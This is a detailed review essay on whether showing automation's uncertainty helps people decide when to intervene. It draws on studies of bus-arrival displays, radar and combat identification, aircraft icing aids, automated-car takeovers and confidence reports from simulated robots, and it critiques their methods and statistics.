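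An operator eventually has to decide whether to step in, but she shouldn't round the probability of success to a yes or no before considering the consequences. Suppose stepping in takes two minutes and always prevents the failure, while a failed grasp takes 20 minutes to clean up. Stepping in saves time on average whenever the chance of failure exceeds 2/20, or 10%. At 85% confidence, the chance of failure is 15%, so letting the robot continue loses three minutes on average. She should therefore step in, but she won't if she has rounded 85% to "it will work".

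### Displays that show possible outcomes

One remedy is to show possible outcomes that people can count. A quantile dot plot does this with dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. For 20 dots, the software divides the predicted distribution into 20 equally likely slices, puts a dot at the middle value of each, and stacks dots that fall close together. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, from the charting tool Vega, applies this to bus arrivals. Someone willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the second dot marks.

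The hospital robot's position along the corridor has a standard deviation of 0.30 m. If a door frame is 0.50 m ahead of the robot's estimated position, one of the 20 dots lies beyond the frame. The operator can see a roughly 1 in 20 chance that the robot has already reached the frame, without knowing what a standard deviation is. With an ordinary density curve, she would have to judge the area under its tail. In her blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, Jessica Hullman explains that people often misjudge such areas, and that dots make the judgement simpler.

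Quantile dot plots have a modest measured advantage over density plots. *When (ish) is My Bus?*, by Kay, Kola and colleagues, proposed them for bus predictions on phones. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with dot plots than with density plots, which made the estimates one to three percentage points more precise.

Better estimates don't guarantee better decisions, so in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to catch a bus and scored each decision by its expected payoff. With 50-dot plots, people earned 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than with a prediction that showed no uncertainty. Their payoffs also varied less from one decision to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points lower than with the prediction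 that showed no uncertainty.

Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus will have come by each moment, did nearly as well. Text did worse than both, and its results depended on which probability it stated. Any single figure has this weakness. A message such as "80% chance of arriving in five minutes or later" suits a person who can accept a 20% risk of missing the bus, but someone on the way to an exam needs a different point in the distribution, which the message doesn't give.

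None of this shows that people can read 50 dots in three seconds. People recognize groups of up to about four objects without counting, so an operator should quickly see one or two dots beyond a door frame. Counting seventeen would take longer, but the operator doesn't need an exact count to see that the risk is large.

### Can an animation be read in a few seconds?

Hypothetical outcome plots, which Hullman and colleagues introduced in 2015, are animations in which each frame shows one outcome drawn at random from the distribution. Viewers judge how often something happens by watching the frames. In one study, people judged plots of two or three quantities much more accurately with these animations than with error bars or with violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is. For a single quantity, accuracy was mostly similar.

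Animation's advantage in showing several quantities could matter for a robot. Suppose a robot and a nurse will each reach a doorway in 5 to 10 seconds. Two separate bars show that their arrival times overlap, but not how often they would meet. If a slow lift door delays both of them, their arrival times will rise and fall together, and they will meet more often than an operator would guess from the bars. In an animation, each frame shows the robot and the nurse together, so the operator can watch for collisions.

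However, what an operator sees in a short animation depends largely on chance. Suppose the arm has a 20% chance of hitting a drip stand and each frame lasts 0.4 seconds, so the operator sees seven complete frames in three seconds. There is a 21% chance that none of them shows a collision and a 15% chance that three or more do, so two operators with the same robot could form opposite impressions. An operator would need 64 frames, or about 26 seconds, to estimate the 20% with a standard error of five percentage points. Faster frames would help only if the operator could still keep track of them.

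That is far too slow for a moving robot, though fine for one that has stopped. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, also found that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less useful for decisions than static ones. A static picture could show all the draws at once. Many methods of estimating policy uncertainty already generate a batch of possible arm movements, which software could draw over the video as faint lines. The operator would then see at a glance whether a fifth of them cross the drip stand, provided the lines did not hide it.

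### Radar contacts and aircraft icing

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, asked people to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. The screen showed the uncertainty about each contact as a degraded icon, a clean icon with a probability, or a degraded icon with a probability. A preliminary study had confirmed that people could sort the degraded icons by uncertainty. In the main task, people who saw only degraded icons did better on some measures than those who also saw probabilities, and equally well on the rest.

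The probabilities didn't help, which is a little surprising because they were more precise. Chung and Wark report the same pattern in target identification, where people performed worse with written confidence beside a symbol than with the symbol alone. They suggest information overload as the cause. People may have spent time reading a number that added nothing they needed beyond the icon.

Degraded icons may not be a good choice in general. In an aircraft-cockpit setting without time pressure or distraction, people read them less consistently and made more errors. They read icons that changed shape much more accurately. In later experiments on similar displays, the format made little difference to performance, but more specific information about the uncertainty improved it. The safest conclusion from the radar task is that people can act on uncertainty without seeing a number.

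The experiments on aircraft icing are closer to a robot handover, because the pilots had to act on an automated aid's diagnosis and then deal with the results. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can be dangerous. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that identified the problem. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw its current confidence, continually updated, with a trend line.

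The pilots who saw updated confidence levels had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The display gave them a reason to doubt the aid in a particular case, which an overall reliability figure cannot do. A falling trend may also be quick to use, because a pilot can see that the aid's confidence is dropping without knowing whether it is at 70% or 60%.

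In a related experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped pilots handle ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with commands. An instruction alone gives a pilot less to check than a status report such as "ice on the tail", which the pilot can compare with how the aircraft responds.

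### Combat identification

Soldiers face a harder version of the same problem when deciding whether a figure is an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes Canadian experiments with simulated versions of an aid for this task. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. A patch of floor shown as empty on a robot operator's screen is similarly ambiguous, because the robot's object detector may have missed something there.

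Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that earlier research had not clearly defined reliance on automation, so they measured it with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily they shoot (response bias). The best response bias depends on p, the share of missing replies that mean an enemy. If shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, the soldier should shoot when the target's appearance is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for an enemy as for a friend.

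With p at 80%, this threshold is 0.25. The soldier should shoot even if the target's appearance is up to four times as likely for a friend. With p at 60%, the threshold rises to 0.67, so appearance should count for much more. The researchers compared each participant's actual bias with the calculated one, which showed whether the person relied on the aid too much or too little. (In a real conflict the two mistakes would rarely be equally bad, and the threshold would have to change accordingly.)

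Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability from experience. Their trust depended on how reliable they believed the aid was, and their reliance depended on their trust, so people with wrong beliefs could rely on a poor aid or neglect a good one. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, they trusted and relied on the aid appropriately, which suggests that people could use a probability in their decisions once they had it.

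In the follow-up experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, participants saw the reliability either as part of the symbol for the target's identity or separately from it. Their reliance was more appropriate when the two were combined. Participants also told friends from enemies better with a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. Combining the two saves the operator a glance and a step of reasoning. If she sees "trolley" in one place and "62%" in another, she has to work out that the figure belongs to the label before she can doubt the label.

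### Air surveillance

In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro and colleagues (2014) tested 22 experienced air traffic operators, who had a few minutes to identify each aircraft and decide which ones deserved attention first. Half the operators saw displays that showed the accuracy of sensor values by line thickness, uncertain positions as semi-transparent circles, and the quality of each track as a number from 0 to 1. The other half saw no uncertainty information.

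Operators who saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification, but they were no faster, more accurate or more confident. They did not report a higher workload. They also called more aircraft hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake.

With 22 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. The shift towards suspicion still matters for a robot's display, because a hospital operator who assumes the worst whenever the screen shows uncertainty will stop the robot more often than necessary, and supplies will arrive late. That may be acceptable if collisions do much more harm than delays, but the designer should know that the display could change how cautious people are without making them better at telling real dangers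 from harmless situations.

### Three seconds to decide

Gardony and colleagues gave people far less time. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked briskly towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The camouflage ranged from one side's pure pattern to an almost even blend of both sides' patterns. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis covered 29.

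In one condition, participants saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed a computer's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached. The flicker conveyed the uncertainty, an approach modelled on hypothetical outcome plots.

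Participants answered in 3.3 seconds on average. There was little evidence that either display changed their error rate. They were wrong 48% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, when the pattern was almost evenly mixed, and 27% of the time when it was pure.

The displays did seem to affect which mistakes people made. The table gives the estimated share of answers that were wrong for figures in a pure pattern:

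| Starting distance and display | Wrong when answering "enemy" | Wrong when answering "friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, ten dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, ten dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, so they were usually right when they did. With the dots, they lost this caution for distant figures. Gardony and colleagues conclude that the soldiers trusted the computer more when they couldn't see well. If so, the added trust didn't help them, since the two error rates converged because "enemy" answers got worse, not because "friend" answers got better. In a real fight, a wrong "enemy" answer would mean shooting at one's own side. The evidence is weak, since the interval around the 18% runs from 6% to 34% and the one around the 33% from 20% to 47%.

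The published results for the bar look similar, with 39% wrong for both answers at the far distance. But the interval printed beside one of those figures runs from 1% to 22%, which excludes 39%, so at least one number in the table must be a misprint.

### Would more time have helped?

Time was short in several of these experiments, but none compared the same display under short and long deadlines. A poor result might therefore come from time pressure, the display or the difficulty of the task.

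Gardony and colleagues come closest to comparing how well people read a display with more and less time. Soldiers in their previous study took 15.7 seconds on average. To speed people up, they added points for performance and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. They also shortened the far distance, made the secondary task harder and introduced the threat estimates. Because so much changed between the two studies, they cannot show whether people read the display worse when they had less time. A coding error also delayed responses to distant figures by about a second, so the researchers did not analyse speed.

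Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, also include time pressure, along with risk and uncertainty, as part of the setting in which people use AI advice, but they do not test its effects. They argue that people have to keep adjusting their reliance when the system's performance fluctuates or other information contradicts the system.

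Experience may partly make up for a lack of time. According to Chung and Wark, earlier studies found that uncertainty significantly slowed decisions by inexperienced people but not by experienced ones. A display that a trained operator can read in five seconds may therefore fail for a nurse who takes over the robot once a month. Showing the uncertainty helped only with fairly easy tasks.

A proper test would give some operators 3 seconds and others 30 to decide whether to stop the same robot, with and without the uncertainty display. If the display helped only the operators with 30 seconds, the problem would be too little time, but if it helped neither group, giving people more time would not fix the problem.

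### Slow readers or the wrong judgement?

People get little from some of these displays, perhaps because they can't process probabilities quickly or because the displays require them to make an unnecessary judgement.

Padilla, Kay and Hullman, in a chapter reproduced in lecture slides by Koop (2021), argue that people understand frequencies fairly automatically, while reasoning with probabilities is slow and prone to error. This fits the radar experiment, where adding probabilities to degraded icons brought no benefit. It also fits the soldiers, who could count the ten dots but had to average them as the row flickered and a possible enemy walked towards them.

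But slow processing can't explain mistakes that people make with plenty of time, such as misreading error bars. Nor does it explain why the air traffic operators, who had minutes, were no more accurate with the uncertainty display. The display showed the accuracy of the sensor readings and the position of each aircraft, but the operators had to decide whether the aircraft was hostile. A large circle around an aircraft was little help with that decision, and the operators had to work out the connection themselves.

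The idea that the display has to match the judgement explains more of the results. Bus passengers did better when they could read off the risk for any departure time than when a sentence gave them one probability. People relied on the combat aid more appropriately when the target's symbol also showed the aid's reliability. The icing pilots had to decide whether to stick with their first response, and a trend in the aid's confidence was directly relevant to that decision. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) make a similar point about the improvements in the radar experiment and in another earlier study, where people had to locate a submarine. Both studies showed uncertainty in a spatial form that matched the task.

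The soldiers' results don't fit this view well. The soldiers needed an estimate of whether the figure was an enemy, but getting one did not reduce their errors. The reason may be slow reading, or it may be the estimate itself, which was least accurate when the figure was far away. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, and in that time a figure walking briskly would have covered only five or six metres. Soldiers who ignored the dots at that point may still have read them correctly.

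## Do drivers take over more safely when the car shows its uncertainty?

In simulators, drivers usually take over more safely when an automated car shows how uncertain it is. It is less clear whether the uncertainty information itself helps, because in most of the experiments the display also gave drivers an earlier warning, and the researchers had arranged for that warning to be correct.

### How simulators measure a takeover

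Researchers mostly use simulators because they can't safely put a stopped car in the path of a car going 70 mph while its driver does a puzzle on a tablet. In a simulator, every driver can meet the same stopped car with the same traffic in the next lane, and the software records the steering and pedals many times a second. Researchers can also freeze the scene to ask drivers what they know about it, as the SAGAT method requires.

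Simulator studies are limited because drivers can't get hurt and failures happen far more often than they would on a road. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) put drivers through two failures in each six-minute drive. These drivers were probably more alert than people whose car has driven itself without trouble for months.

The main measure of safety is based on time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if it kept its current speed. At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a stopped vehicle 219 metres ahead is seven seconds away. If the driver does nothing for two seconds, five seconds remain. The minimum time to collision is the lowest value before the driver avoids the obstacle, and a higher minimum is safer.

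Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first movement of the steering wheel or a pedal. A startled driver may grab the wheel within a second and swerve into the next lane, so a short takeover time is not necessarily safe. Hopkins cites a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers who got less warning responded faster but took over less well. Many studies therefore also measure how sharply drivers steer and brake.

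### A questioning face and seven bars

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), an early test of an uncertainty display in a car, compared drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol with drivers who saw no uncertainty information. According to Hopkins, the symbol was a cartoon face with a questioning look, which appeared on the dashboard three seconds before a situation the car might not be able to handle. Drivers had to act in only some of these situations.

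When the automation failed, the minimum time to collision was on average 1.1 seconds longer with the symbol. Drivers who saw it also seemed to have better situation awareness and to know more about how the car could fail. They trusted the car more and were more willing to accept it.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulator with snowy conditions. Some of the drivers had a display, always on, of seven stacked bars that emptied as visibility and the automation's reliability fell. A red marker beside the second bar showed the level below which the automation might no longer cope. Drivers with the display took over faster than those without it, even though they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They also trusted the car less.

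Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* that showing uncertainty raised drivers' trust in Beller's study and lowered it in Helldin's. The two results are compatible if Beller's drivers started with too little trust and Helldin's with too much. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) note in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* that Helldin and colleagues argued that their drivers' lower trust was more appropriate.

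The displays may also have given drivers different impressions of the car. The face was absent most of the time, so a driver could reasonably conclude that the car could detect its own limits and was working well otherwise. In snow, the emptying bars constantly reminded drivers that the car was having difficulty. No study has compared the two displays in the same weather, so this explanation is a guess.

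Hopkins suggests two other reasons why drivers spent more time on other tasks with the bars but not with the face. The first is that Beller's drivers still had to steer, while Helldin's car controlled both speed and steering. But Beller and colleagues call their system "highly automated", which normally means the car steers as well. The second reason is more convincing. Drivers who checked the bars regularly could expect more notice than the three seconds the face provided, so they could look away for longer.

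Hopkins describes a 2015 study by Stockert and colleagues that tested a third display, a bar under the car's speed that turned from green to yellow to red as the cruise control became less confident. When the automation failed, drivers with the bar braked four seconds sooner on average. They trusted the cruise control more, as Beller's drivers did, but spent less time on their other task. Drivers did better with all three displays even though the effects on trust and attention differed, so a change in trust is a poor guide to whether a display makes takeovers safer.

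### A heartbeat in the fog

In the most detailed of these experiments, by Kunze and colleagues, drivers had seven seconds to avoid a collision. The instrument cluster showed a stylized heartbeat with the rate beside it in beats per minute. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat because people's hearts beat faster when they make stressful decisions with poor information. They expected small differences in a rate to be easier to read than small differences in a facial expression.

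The displayed heart rate depended only on the fog. It was 50 beats per minute when visibility was about 1,000 metres and rose by 30 for every 305 metres of visibility lost, up to 140 at 91 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase. Fog is a plausible source of uncertainty because its droplets scatter the laser pulses that some automated cars use to measure distance.

Thirty-four people took part, about half with the heartbeat and half without. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, they spent 20 minutes on a simulated British motorway while the car drove itself at 70 mph, changing lanes and overtaking. As it drove, they searched for a target shape among distractors on a tablet attached to the centre console. The automation failed only once. The fog was thickest, and the heartbeat therefore fastest, in the last 40 seconds before the takeover request. A stopped vehicle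 then blocked the lane while another car was passing on the right.

| Average during the takeover | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Takeover time | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in takeover time was not. Drivers with the heartbeat kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply, but they may not have reacted any faster. The published test result implies a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the improvement in minimum time to collision. This interval is wide because each driver had only one takeover.

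Even if the difference in takeover time was real, it could hardly explain the whole improvement. Reacting 0.27 seconds sooner gives a driver 0.27 more seconds at that moment, but the minimum time to collision improved by 1.12 seconds. Most of the improvement must have come from what drivers did after they first touched the controls, which would have depended on what they already knew about the traffic.

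Knowing where other cars were mattered in this fog. At 70 mph, a car covers 91 metres in just under three seconds, so the stopped vehicle was probably still out of sight when the request sounded. A driver who already knew that a car was passing on the right could decide how to respond as soon as the obstacle appeared, while one who had just looked up from the tablet had to take in the fog, the passing car and the obstacle almost at once.

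Two other results support this explanation. About midway through the drive, the researchers froze a scene that resembled the later takeover but had no stopped vehicle, and asked drivers about their surroundings. Drivers with the heartbeat gave significantly more correct answers. Eye tracking also showed that they shifted their attention before the takeover. When the fog thickened, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, and the share spent on the tablet fell by the same amount. Over 40 seconds, that is almost nine more seconds looking at the road.

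Drivers without the heartbeat didn't significantly change where they looked, although the same fog was in front of them. Their trust ratings didn't vary with visibility either, whereas trust fell as the fog thickened among drivers with the heartbeat. The heartbeat contained no information that drivers couldn't have got from the windscreen, but it helped by making them act on the fog when they would otherwise have kept searching the tablet.

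The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Before the request, drivers who saw it spent about 12% of their viewing time on the display. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear conditions, and reported significantly more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. The groups did not differ significantly on the other workload questions, including frustration. The display does not seem to have made drivers nervous, since their own heart rates were about the same in both groups.

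These drawbacks could grow with experience. Kunze and colleagues point out that people may stop making the effort if the car keeps driving safely. They also cite a study by Large and colleagues in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. Twenty minutes of driving is too short to reveal either problem.

### Displays that need less watching

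If the main drawback is having to look at the display, designers could use a signal that drivers notice without looking. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019), a doctoral thesis by the heartbeat study's first author, replaces the heartbeat with light at the edge of the driver's vision and vibration in the seat. In another simulator experiment, drivers with the new display made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort than drivers with the heartbeat. Kunze concludes from the driving and trust data that the benefits remained.

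This is good evidence that the heartbeat's format caused much of the extra work, but weaker evidence about safety. The experiment compared two uncertainty displays, and an experiment of ordinary size can easily miss a moderate difference in takeover safety. According to the thesis, showing more detail, such as separate values for steering and speed control, can raise workload.

Putting the display close to what the driver is watching worked badly in an experiment by Gerber and colleagues. They studied conditional automation, in which the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car asks. In a simulator, 215 people watched short documentaries on a head-up display in front of the road. Some saw only the video. Others also saw bars on either side of it, which grew and changed from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the message "check environment" replaced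 the picture whenever uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

The researchers had filmed the road scene on a real 14-minute drive. To set the uncertainty, they asked 18 experts in automated driving to watch the film and turn a mouse wheel to rate how stable or complex each moment was. Participants had to press a button whenever they saw a sign the researchers had added to the roadside. They also expected questions about the documentaries afterwards, so they had reasons to watch both the road and the documentaries.

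| Group | Average time looking at the video |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s |
| Uncertainty bars | 512 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s |

People with the bars watched the video for 39 seconds longer than people with the video alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. The bars didn't shift people's attention towards the road as the heartbeat did. They may have reassured people that they didn't need to check the road, which would fit the longer periods that Helldin's drivers spent on other tasks.

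Both groups with interruptions watched the video significantly less than the group with the video alone, partly because there was nothing to watch during an interruption. But they still looked at it less when Gerber and colleagues compared only the periods when the video was playing for everyone. People seem to have kept checking the road for a while after the video came back.

The bars may have been more useful with interruptions. Near the end of the drive, when a pedestrian looked likely to step into the road, people who had both the bars and the interruptions looked at the hazard sooner than people who had only the interruptions. The bars would have let them anticipate an interruption. But over the whole drive, the two groups spent about the same amount of time watching the video.

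The experiment measured gaze and usability, and nobody had to take over, so it can't show whether the interruptions would have prevented a collision. People who spent less time looking at the video may also have been looking at the bars rather than the road. Still, the results suggest that a designer who wants people to watch the road shouldn't rely on them to respond to a gauge. Pausing whatever they are watching is more effective, and according to Gerber and colleagues it didn't make the system less usable.

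### A takeover request against a reliability display

Most studies compare driving with an uncertainty display to driving without one. Hopkins asked whether a continuous display is better than an ordinary takeover request. She tested 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or automatic lane keeping. She taught them how both systems worked and where each was likely to fail. Each person then drove four times, twice with a display and twice without, and could earn money by doing a word-matching task on a tablet beside the dashboard.

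Six seconds before a failure, 19 drivers received a takeover request, which consisted of a loud beep and a picture of orange hands on a steering wheel. The other 17 had a seven-bar reliability display copied from Helldin and colleagues. It fell to five bars 26 seconds before the failure, four at 20 seconds and three at 14 seconds. At six seconds, it dropped below its threshold and turned orange, and the same beep sounded.

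The car failed in two ways. In the predictable failure, it came to a junction and followed the painted edge line into a turning lane. Drivers had learned that lane keeping could fail at junctions and could anticipate this failure. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason.

| | Takeover request | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|
| Took over before the predictable failure | 37% | 94% |
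| Took over before the unpredictable failure | 41% | 82% |
| Average moment of takeover, predictable failure | 0.65 s before | 3.02 s before |
| Average moment of takeover, unpredictable failure | 0.56 s before | 2.71 s before |

Without a display, almost every driver took over only after the car had gone wrong, so even the plain request was a large improvement. The request also raised the share of drivers who had their hands on the wheel before the failure, from 21% to 95% when the failure was predictable and from 6% to 100% when it was unpredictable.

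The reliability display led people to take control about two seconds earlier than the request did. They also steered more smoothly at the predictable failure. At the unpredictable failure, how well people drove after taking control did not differ significantly between the two displays, perhaps because drivers who looked up saw nothing that would help them prepare. Trust, workload and time spent on the tablet also did not differ significantly between the displays.

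Hopkins herself says this comparison was unfair, because every fall in the bars led to a failure. The reliability display was in effect a takeover request that began 20 seconds earlier. She recommends that future experiments use displays that rise and fall throughout the drive.

On average, drivers with the reliability display took over about three seconds after the beep, while those with the request took more than five seconds. Drivers with the display therefore didn't usually take control when its bars first began to fall. They seem to have used those 20 seconds to prepare, so that they could decide faster once they heard the beep.

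### How much of the benefit is early warning?

Hopkins's problem is common. In each of the experiments below, people with the uncertainty signal learned that something might be wrong before the comparison group did:

| Experiment | Uncertainty signal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Face appears 3 s before an uncertain situation | No symbol |
| Kunze and colleagues | Heartbeat at its fastest for 40 s before the request | The same request, without a heartbeat |
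| Hopkins | Bars fall from 26 s before the failure | Request 6 s before the failure |

The experiment with the vibrating belt that pointed towards vehicles hidden in fog had the same weakness. To find out what showing the uncertainty adds, researchers would need a comparison group that gets a plain warning at the same time. In the heartbeat experiment, this could have been a chime and the words "watch the road" 40 seconds before the takeover request. If those drivers had also reached a minimum time to collision of about 2.8 seconds, the heartbeat would have helped only by making people look up.

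Newer work has the same difficulty. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested an alert that came before the takeover request to communicate uncertainty and prepare the driver. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat experiment.) Sixty people took part online in simulated scenarios with different traffic and different distracting activities. With the alert, participants gave higher ratings for notice and preparedness, found the timing of the request more appropriate, and reported a better understanding of the reason for it.

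Unsurprisingly, people who got an extra, earlier alert rated their notice time more highly. They also said they better understood why the car asked them to take over, which is more interesting because people often don't know the reason. But people can feel they understand the reason without being able to name it correctly, and these ratings came from people watching at home. The alert made switching from another task only modestly easier, and switching remained hard for people who were very distracted.

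Some evidence suggests that an uncertainty display helps drivers in ways an early alarm would not. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers' trust and the number of search tasks they solved rose step by step across the four levels of visibility. Drivers were adjusting how closely they watched the car throughout the drive, and a single alarm before the failure couldn't have helped them do that. Beller's face also appeared before many situations that needed no action, so it gave drivers a reason to look and left them to decide what to do.

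These findings show that people can use several levels of uncertainty to divide their attention, but not that doing so leads to safer takeovers than a simple, timely warning. The difference matters less to a designer if the car must compute its uncertainty to give an early warning. The car then needs the estimate either way, but the driver may not need to see a number or a gauge. An alert at a well-chosen threshold might work as well and require less watching.

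### If the display is wrong

The other doubt about these results is that the displays were accurate by design. In the heartbeat experiment, the software set the heart rate directly from the exact thickness of the fog, without having to estimate whether the car's sensors could detect the road. The researchers placed the failure in the thickest fog, so the display was at its maximum when drivers needed to take over. If the car had missed a stopped vehicle in clear weather, the display would have shown 50 beats per minute, indicating low uncertainty.

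Hopkins's bars were even further from what a real car could show. They began to fall 26 seconds before the car veered off a straight road because the simulator's software already had the location of the failure. A real car would usually have no such notice of a sudden sensor or software fault. In the robot experiments with LM-X, the first alarm came about 1.5 seconds before the failure. The 82% of drivers who took over before the unpredictable failure were therefore responding to an excellent forecast that a real car could rarely provide.

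A display can err by showing high uncertainty when nothing happens, but the evidence on this kind of error is fairly reassuring. Beller's drivers did better with an uncertainty symbol even though it often appeared when they had nothing to do, and drivers in the heartbeat experiment went through intermediate levels of fog without a failure. Over months of driving, though, people might learn to ignore a display if nothing usually happens after it shows high uncertainty.

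Neither the heartbeat experiment nor Hopkins's included the more dangerous case, in which the display shows low uncertainty just before a failure. The longer glances away from the road in Helldin's study suggest that a driver who has learned to look up when the bars fall may look up less when they are full. If the car then fails, that driver could be worse off than one who never had a display and checked the road from time to time.

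Researchers usually report averages, which could hide this harm. Suppose a heartbeat display rises before 60% of failures, and drivers in those cases average a minimum time to collision of 2.77 seconds, as in the experiment. In the other 40%, the display stays low and every driver crashes, which counts as a minimum time to collision of zero. The overall average would be 1.66 seconds, slightly better than the 1.64 seconds for drivers without a display.

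This is an extreme case, since a takeover request would still give some drivers time to react, but it shows why experiments need to include failures that the display misses and report them separately. One group could see a display on which uncertainty rises before most failures but not all, another could get a plain alert at the same moments, and a third could get only the takeover request. Comparing the first two groups would show whether drivers benefit from seeing the uncertainty. Comparing the first and third groups on only the missed failures would show how much drivers lose by relying on a display that is sometimes wrong.

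## Do robot operators intervene better when the robot reports its confidence?

There is less evidence about robot operators than about drivers. In the largest experiment described here, people lost fewer simulated robots when the robot reported its confidence before setting off, but they also abandoned more tasks. The other studies are small, involve no handover, or change the controls along with the display.

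A remote operator has less information than a driver. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment could see the fog, and in a real car they would also have felt the brakes and heard the tyres. The hospital operator sees a camera picture but can't feel whether the robot is tilting, slipping or pushing against something. The robot may also detect more of its surroundings than its connection can transmit. She may therefore learn something from its confidence report that she couldn't find out otherwise, but that also makes the report hard to check.

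The operator may also have several robots to look after. One expert whom Wolf and Diermeyer interviewed stressed that remote operation pays only if operators use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring the fleet. Unlike most drivers, she can often leave the robot where it is or cancel the trip, so experiments with robots need to count abandoned tasks as well as failures.

### A report before the robot sets off

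In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people recruited online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed obstacles only near the robot and in places it had already explored. Debris could knock the robot onto a neighbouring square when it was driving itself, and entering a crater ended the task in failure. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort.

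Before some tasks, a sentence above the map stated the robot's confidence, for example that the green robot had "good confidence in navigating to the goal". The software calculated this confidence by simulating the task 100 times under automatic control. Each run gained 100 points for reaching the goal or lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost one point for every move. The software then compared the runs that ended above zero with those that ended below it, weighting each by its points.

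Suppose 80 runs reach the goal after 40 moves and score 60 points each, while 20 end in a crater after 20 moves and score −120 each. Averaged over all 100 runs, gains are 48 points and losses are 24, a ratio of 2. The next step converts the ratio to a score from −1 to 1. A score below −0.75 means "very bad" confidence, −0.75 to −0.25 means "bad", −0.25 to 0.25 means "fair", 0.25 to 0.75 means "good", and above 0.75 means "very good".

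The software can't have used exactly the published formula for this conversion. With the threshold at zero, the formula never gives a negative score, yet some robots reported "bad" and "very bad" confidence. Taking the logarithm of the ratio first would fix this. The score would then be the gains minus the losses, divided by their sum. In the example, that gives 0.33, or "good".

If this correction is right, participants probably misunderstood the confidence labels. The instructions explained "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. But if only half of the runs in the example succeeded, the gains would be 30 and the losses 60, and the robot would report "bad" confidence. The label reflects the size of the possible losses as well as how often the robot fails. That may be what an operator needs to decide whether to step in, but she should know that the label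 isn't a probability.

### Fewer failures and more aborted tasks

Each person did about eight tasks, some with a report and some without. Some participants got "informed" reports, which came from the simulations. For the others, the software picked one of the five labels at random. Some robots always followed the computed route, while others did so only half the time and otherwise moved at random. Nobody told the participants which kind of robot or report they had.

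Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues describe the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22, which measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). However, their chi-squared of 19.8 over 904 tasks implies a V of about 0.15, which is a small effect. The test also appears to treat every task as independent, although each person contributed several, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

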